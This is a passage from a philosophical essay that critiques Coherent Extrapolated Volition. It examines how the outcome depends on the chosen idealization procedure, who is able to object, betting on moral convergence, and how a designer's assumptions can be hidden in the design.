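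They can strike out only what they notice, though, and the first procedure may have left them content with its mistakes. History suggests that moral progress also depends heavily on who can object. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that groups who suffered discrimination often won better treatment through protests, strikes and persuasion. Chickens can't do this, and humans slaughter some 200 million of them a day. People may eventually design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. People who never come into existence can't complain about that either. If the first procedure leaves such beings out and idealized humans are satisfied, nobody will object to the omission.

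An exchange in Yudkowsky's paper raises the problem for people who can speak up. Christian Rovner worries that a majority under CEV could coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky answers that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, because nothing else records them. If most idealized people don't believe in a right, it may disappear. Yudkowsky offers Rovner a Last Judge with an off switch, and says guaranteeing more would amount to taking over the world.

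Rovner could in principle get the coercion removed, but only through the people who favour it. He is like the six voters who can't lower a seven-vote threshold, except that he may have far fewer allies. CEV can be corrected, which is an advantage over a fixed list of principles, but this is a weaker defence against someone whose objection the procedure gives no grounds for acting on.

### Everyone starts somewhere

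CEV's critics also rely on views they haven't fully justified. A philosopher who thinks the first procedure gives too little weight to consent got her own view of consent from her upbringing, education and temperament. In a 2008 essay, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky argued more generally that someone who wonders whether she can trust her own mind can only use that same mind to examine it. The best she can do is use all of her present judgment and leave none of it exempt from question. In 2004, when a reader suggested that a few people's vision might be a better goal than humanity's, he had similarly asked how the AI could know what is better, or wiser, except by looking at somebody's judgment.

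Every alternative to CEV also depends on its starting point, so the complaint that CEV does fails. A fixed list of principles depends on who wrote it, a popular vote depends on who may vote, and a decision not to build the AI leaves the future to whoever has power now.

Having to start somewhere is a much weaker excuse for a designer who chooses for everyone than for a person who chooses only for himself. If Fred starts from his islands' idea of a good life and never gets beyond it, he lives with the result. If he builds that idea into an AI that governs the world, billions of people who started elsewhere live with it too. If no starting point is privileged, the designer's isn't either, so she owes other people a justification that doesn't assume she began in the right place.

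### Advice to an opponent

Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give an opponent who was building the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They imagine an atheist American programmer and ask what they would tell him. He wouldn't listen if they told him to implement the Qur'an, so they look for advice general enough to rescue someone from fundamental errors he can't see in himself. To persuade him, they could point out that he would want them to follow the same advice.

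Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and thought faster, rather than trust his present self. They would fear that this version still shared too many of his mistakes, so they would tell him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also want him to extrapolate people far enough for everyone to accept Islam. This advice is more or less CEV, and Yudkowsky follows it himself.

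The test handles plain self-interest well. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it is fair for Dennis to own the world. Anyone may advise Yudkowsky on whether to listen to Dennis, but Yudkowsky will delete the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. An adviser who can't ask for the world herself has little reason to want Dennis to have it.

Deleting names doesn't remove philosophical disagreements, however. A libertarian could advise any opponent to extrapolate each person separately, and a believer in collective decisions could advise extrapolating people together. Neither needs to mention a name, and both can say their advice would protect the world from a terrible mistake. Someone who trusts scripture more than reflection might advise everyone not to extrapolate at all.

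The agreement Yudkowsky imagines may also depend on each side expecting to win. Suppose the two sides would have equal chances in a fight for control of the AI, and each thinks CEV has a 70% chance of ending with its own view. Both then prefer CEV to fighting, although they can't both be right, since the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. If they learned that the true chances were 80% and 20%, the side with 20% would do better to fight. Yudkowsky seems aware of this danger. He says he wouldn't want the terrorists to check the outcome and find that everyone ends up an atheist. He would rather they imagined Islam triumphant and weren't tempted to meddle.

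Their ignorance doesn't make the agreement worthless. People often accept a fair trial partly because they don't know the verdict. The weaker side might also keep to the agreement if fighting is dangerous enough. If a fight had a 70% chance of ruining everyone, each side's chance of winning would be only

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15,

so even the side with 20% would do better under CEV. But it would then be accepting CEV as a truce, and some other first procedure might have served just as well. Yudkowsky himself says he doesn't know whether several careful projects would find anything to fight over.

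### Acting only where procedures agree

Designers could rely less on any single starting point by having the AI act only where many procedures agree. Carlsmith thinks some vagueness about idealization may be harmless, just as there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes someone bald. Even if his plausible idealized versions disagree about much else, hardly any would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to that would be a mistake. Likewise, people who can't agree on a voting rule can still unanimously reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

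Suppose the designers list three procedures and ask the people each one produces the same three questions.

| Procedure | Turn the islands into paperclips? | End ageing? | Extrapolate infants on their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years at a university | No | Yes | No |
| Ten years in a monastery | No | No | No |
| Ten years alone with every book | No | Yes | Yes |

All three procedures reject the paperclips, so the AI can rule those out, but it has to leave the other questions open. It would end ageing if the monastery weren't on the list, and it would decide that infants belong with everyone else if the solitary reader weren't. If the designers added a procedure that trains people to love paperclips, the AI couldn't even rule out paperclips. Somebody therefore has to decide which procedures are plausible enough to list, and people will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree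 about where to start.

The disagreement does less damage here. An unnecessary procedure on the list usually just limits what the AI may do, whereas people could lose everything if a bad procedure were in sole charge. A designer can also invite her critics to add procedures, which she can't do if there is room for only one. But doing nothing isn't neutral, as the rule that favours objections already showed. If the AI leaves infants alone, they will grow into human adults, which is the same outcome the collective procedure would have produced.

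### Nobody's idealized self is in charge

Carlsmith would let people refuse to follow their idealized selves even if every idealization procedure gave the same result. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that what the friend would become is just one more fact, and that the friend has to decide how to respond to it.

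He illustrates this with a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but is no cleverer than he is. He trusts the ghost a great deal, partly because it is so ordinary. If it made copies of itself, acquired limitless technology and built a civilization, he would at first be inclined to defer to it. As it became stranger, he would trust it less, until calling its values right or wrong for him would be more like making a decision than discovering something. He thinks people have to make such choices throughout the process, and that these choices partly create their values.

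The charge of smuggling may be mistaken if people create part of the answer by choosing, because then there was no complete answer for the designer to distort. Yudkowsky comes close to this view. He doubts that one grand theory will settle what people should care about, and expects that they will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision." He adds that CEV has no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions if he disagreed with it.

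This doesn't help the designers much, because Carlsmith's hypothetical selves only advise him, whereas CEV's AI acts on what idealized people conclude. Someone who rejects their conclusion can't stop the AI from acting on it. And if choosing a procedure partly creates values, designers who choose one for everybody create some of everybody's values, which seems worse than distorting them. Yudkowsky expected CEV to turn gradually into direct voting as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. That would return the choice to actual people, but the AI would judge when they were ready, using standards derived from the first procedure.

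### Betting on convergence

Someone who doubts that idealization procedures converge might still act as if they did. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, describes the reasoning. If the procedures converge, a person who sticks to her present convictions may miss the answer they converge on. If they don't, no outcome is more correct than any other, so she loses nothing by reflecting. Either way, she should reflect with an open mind and follow the result.

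Gloor accepts this for people who don't yet know what they value, but objects that people with settled convictions have something to lose. Suppose Maya understands the alternatives and has devoted her life to relieving suffering. If procedures converge on something else, following them is worth 1 and keeping her convictions is worth 0. If they don't converge, keeping her convictions is worth 1 to her, and following one arbitrary procedure is worth only 0.3. With p as the probability of convergence, her options are worth

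follow: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.3
keep: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1,

so she should follow the procedure only if p is above about 0.41. The bet is no longer free.

Gloor thinks Maya's convictions matter in the same way as the answer on which everybody would converge, although one might object that the shared answer matters more. The shared answer would deserve attention because people who reflect as well as they can are drawn to it, and Maya is already drawn to her own. He compares her to a marathon runner who knows that sprinters have a different ideal of fitness. The runner has no reason to give up marathons unless the sprinters' disagreement shows that she has made a mistake. Carlsmith agreed in reply that confidence is a reason for caution about idealization, but thought that uncertain people might reasonably be cautious too.

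A designer who has everyone reflect with an open mind makes the bet for Maya and risks her convictions. The designer could instead let people protect the convictions they care about most, but that would also let the sect's devotee protect his.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a different reason to act as if convergence will be broad, based on how much good a person could do. If there is almost no convergence, the obvious plan is to seek power for one's own values. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplies it by a hundred. She might raise the value of the future, by her own lights, to about a millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. Now suppose that convergence is broad, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving future would achieve 10% of the best possible value on average. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000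 would add

0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

which is also a millionth, and they think a dedicated person could do better than that.

This comparison is about what to work on. It gives no evidence that convergence will happen, so it can't refute the premise that the outcome depends on the start. The Forethought essay also makes an exception for anyone who can enormously multiply her power. The designer of the first procedure may be such a person, and for her the same arithmetic could favour writing her own values into the procedure.

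### Three separate complaints

Critics sometimes confuse the complaint that CEV's result depends on its starting point with the complaints that the starting point is contested and that the dependence is hidden. A result can depend on its starting point without favouring anyone's philosophy. Yudkowsky jokes that he will roll thirteen dice to set the AI's random seeds, then auction them as the dice that determined the fate of the human species. The future might really depend on those dice, but nobody could accuse him of rolling them for philosophical reasons.

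Yudkowsky did take a side when he chose to extrapolate humanity collectively. But he announced the choice, defended it and admitted that it might be wrong, so he didn't smuggle it in, though Rovner can still say that he had no right to decide this for everybody.

A commitment is smuggled only if nobody has defended it, perhaps because nobody noticed it. The blog post *Reminder* describes a likely example. It suggests that researchers who want AI to share or serve human values have avoided a hard problem by imagining that the people it serves are like themselves, unsure of their values and willing to examine them through careful philosophical reflection. Neither Maya nor the sect's devotee is like that. A procedure designed for people eager to reflect treats Maya's and the devotee's convictions as opinions still under review.

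Gloor describes another possible case, in which designs for ideal reflection pause the outside world, as they often do, so that people have unlimited time and no emergencies. He suspects that people with no poverty to relieve and nobody to rescue would be more likely to see themselves as guardians of a future utopia than as opponents of present injustice. He leaves open whether that would be good or bad. A designer who paused the world just to give people time to think could easily fail to realize that she had made a moral choice.

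She can publish every assumption she knows about, but she needs other people to find the rest. Opponents are more likely to notice what she takes for granted, so they would be useful even if they could never agree on what advice to give her. Once they point out an assumption, she can defend it or change it. If she keeps it, people who reject it will still have to live with the result, but their complaint will be about her right to choose for them.
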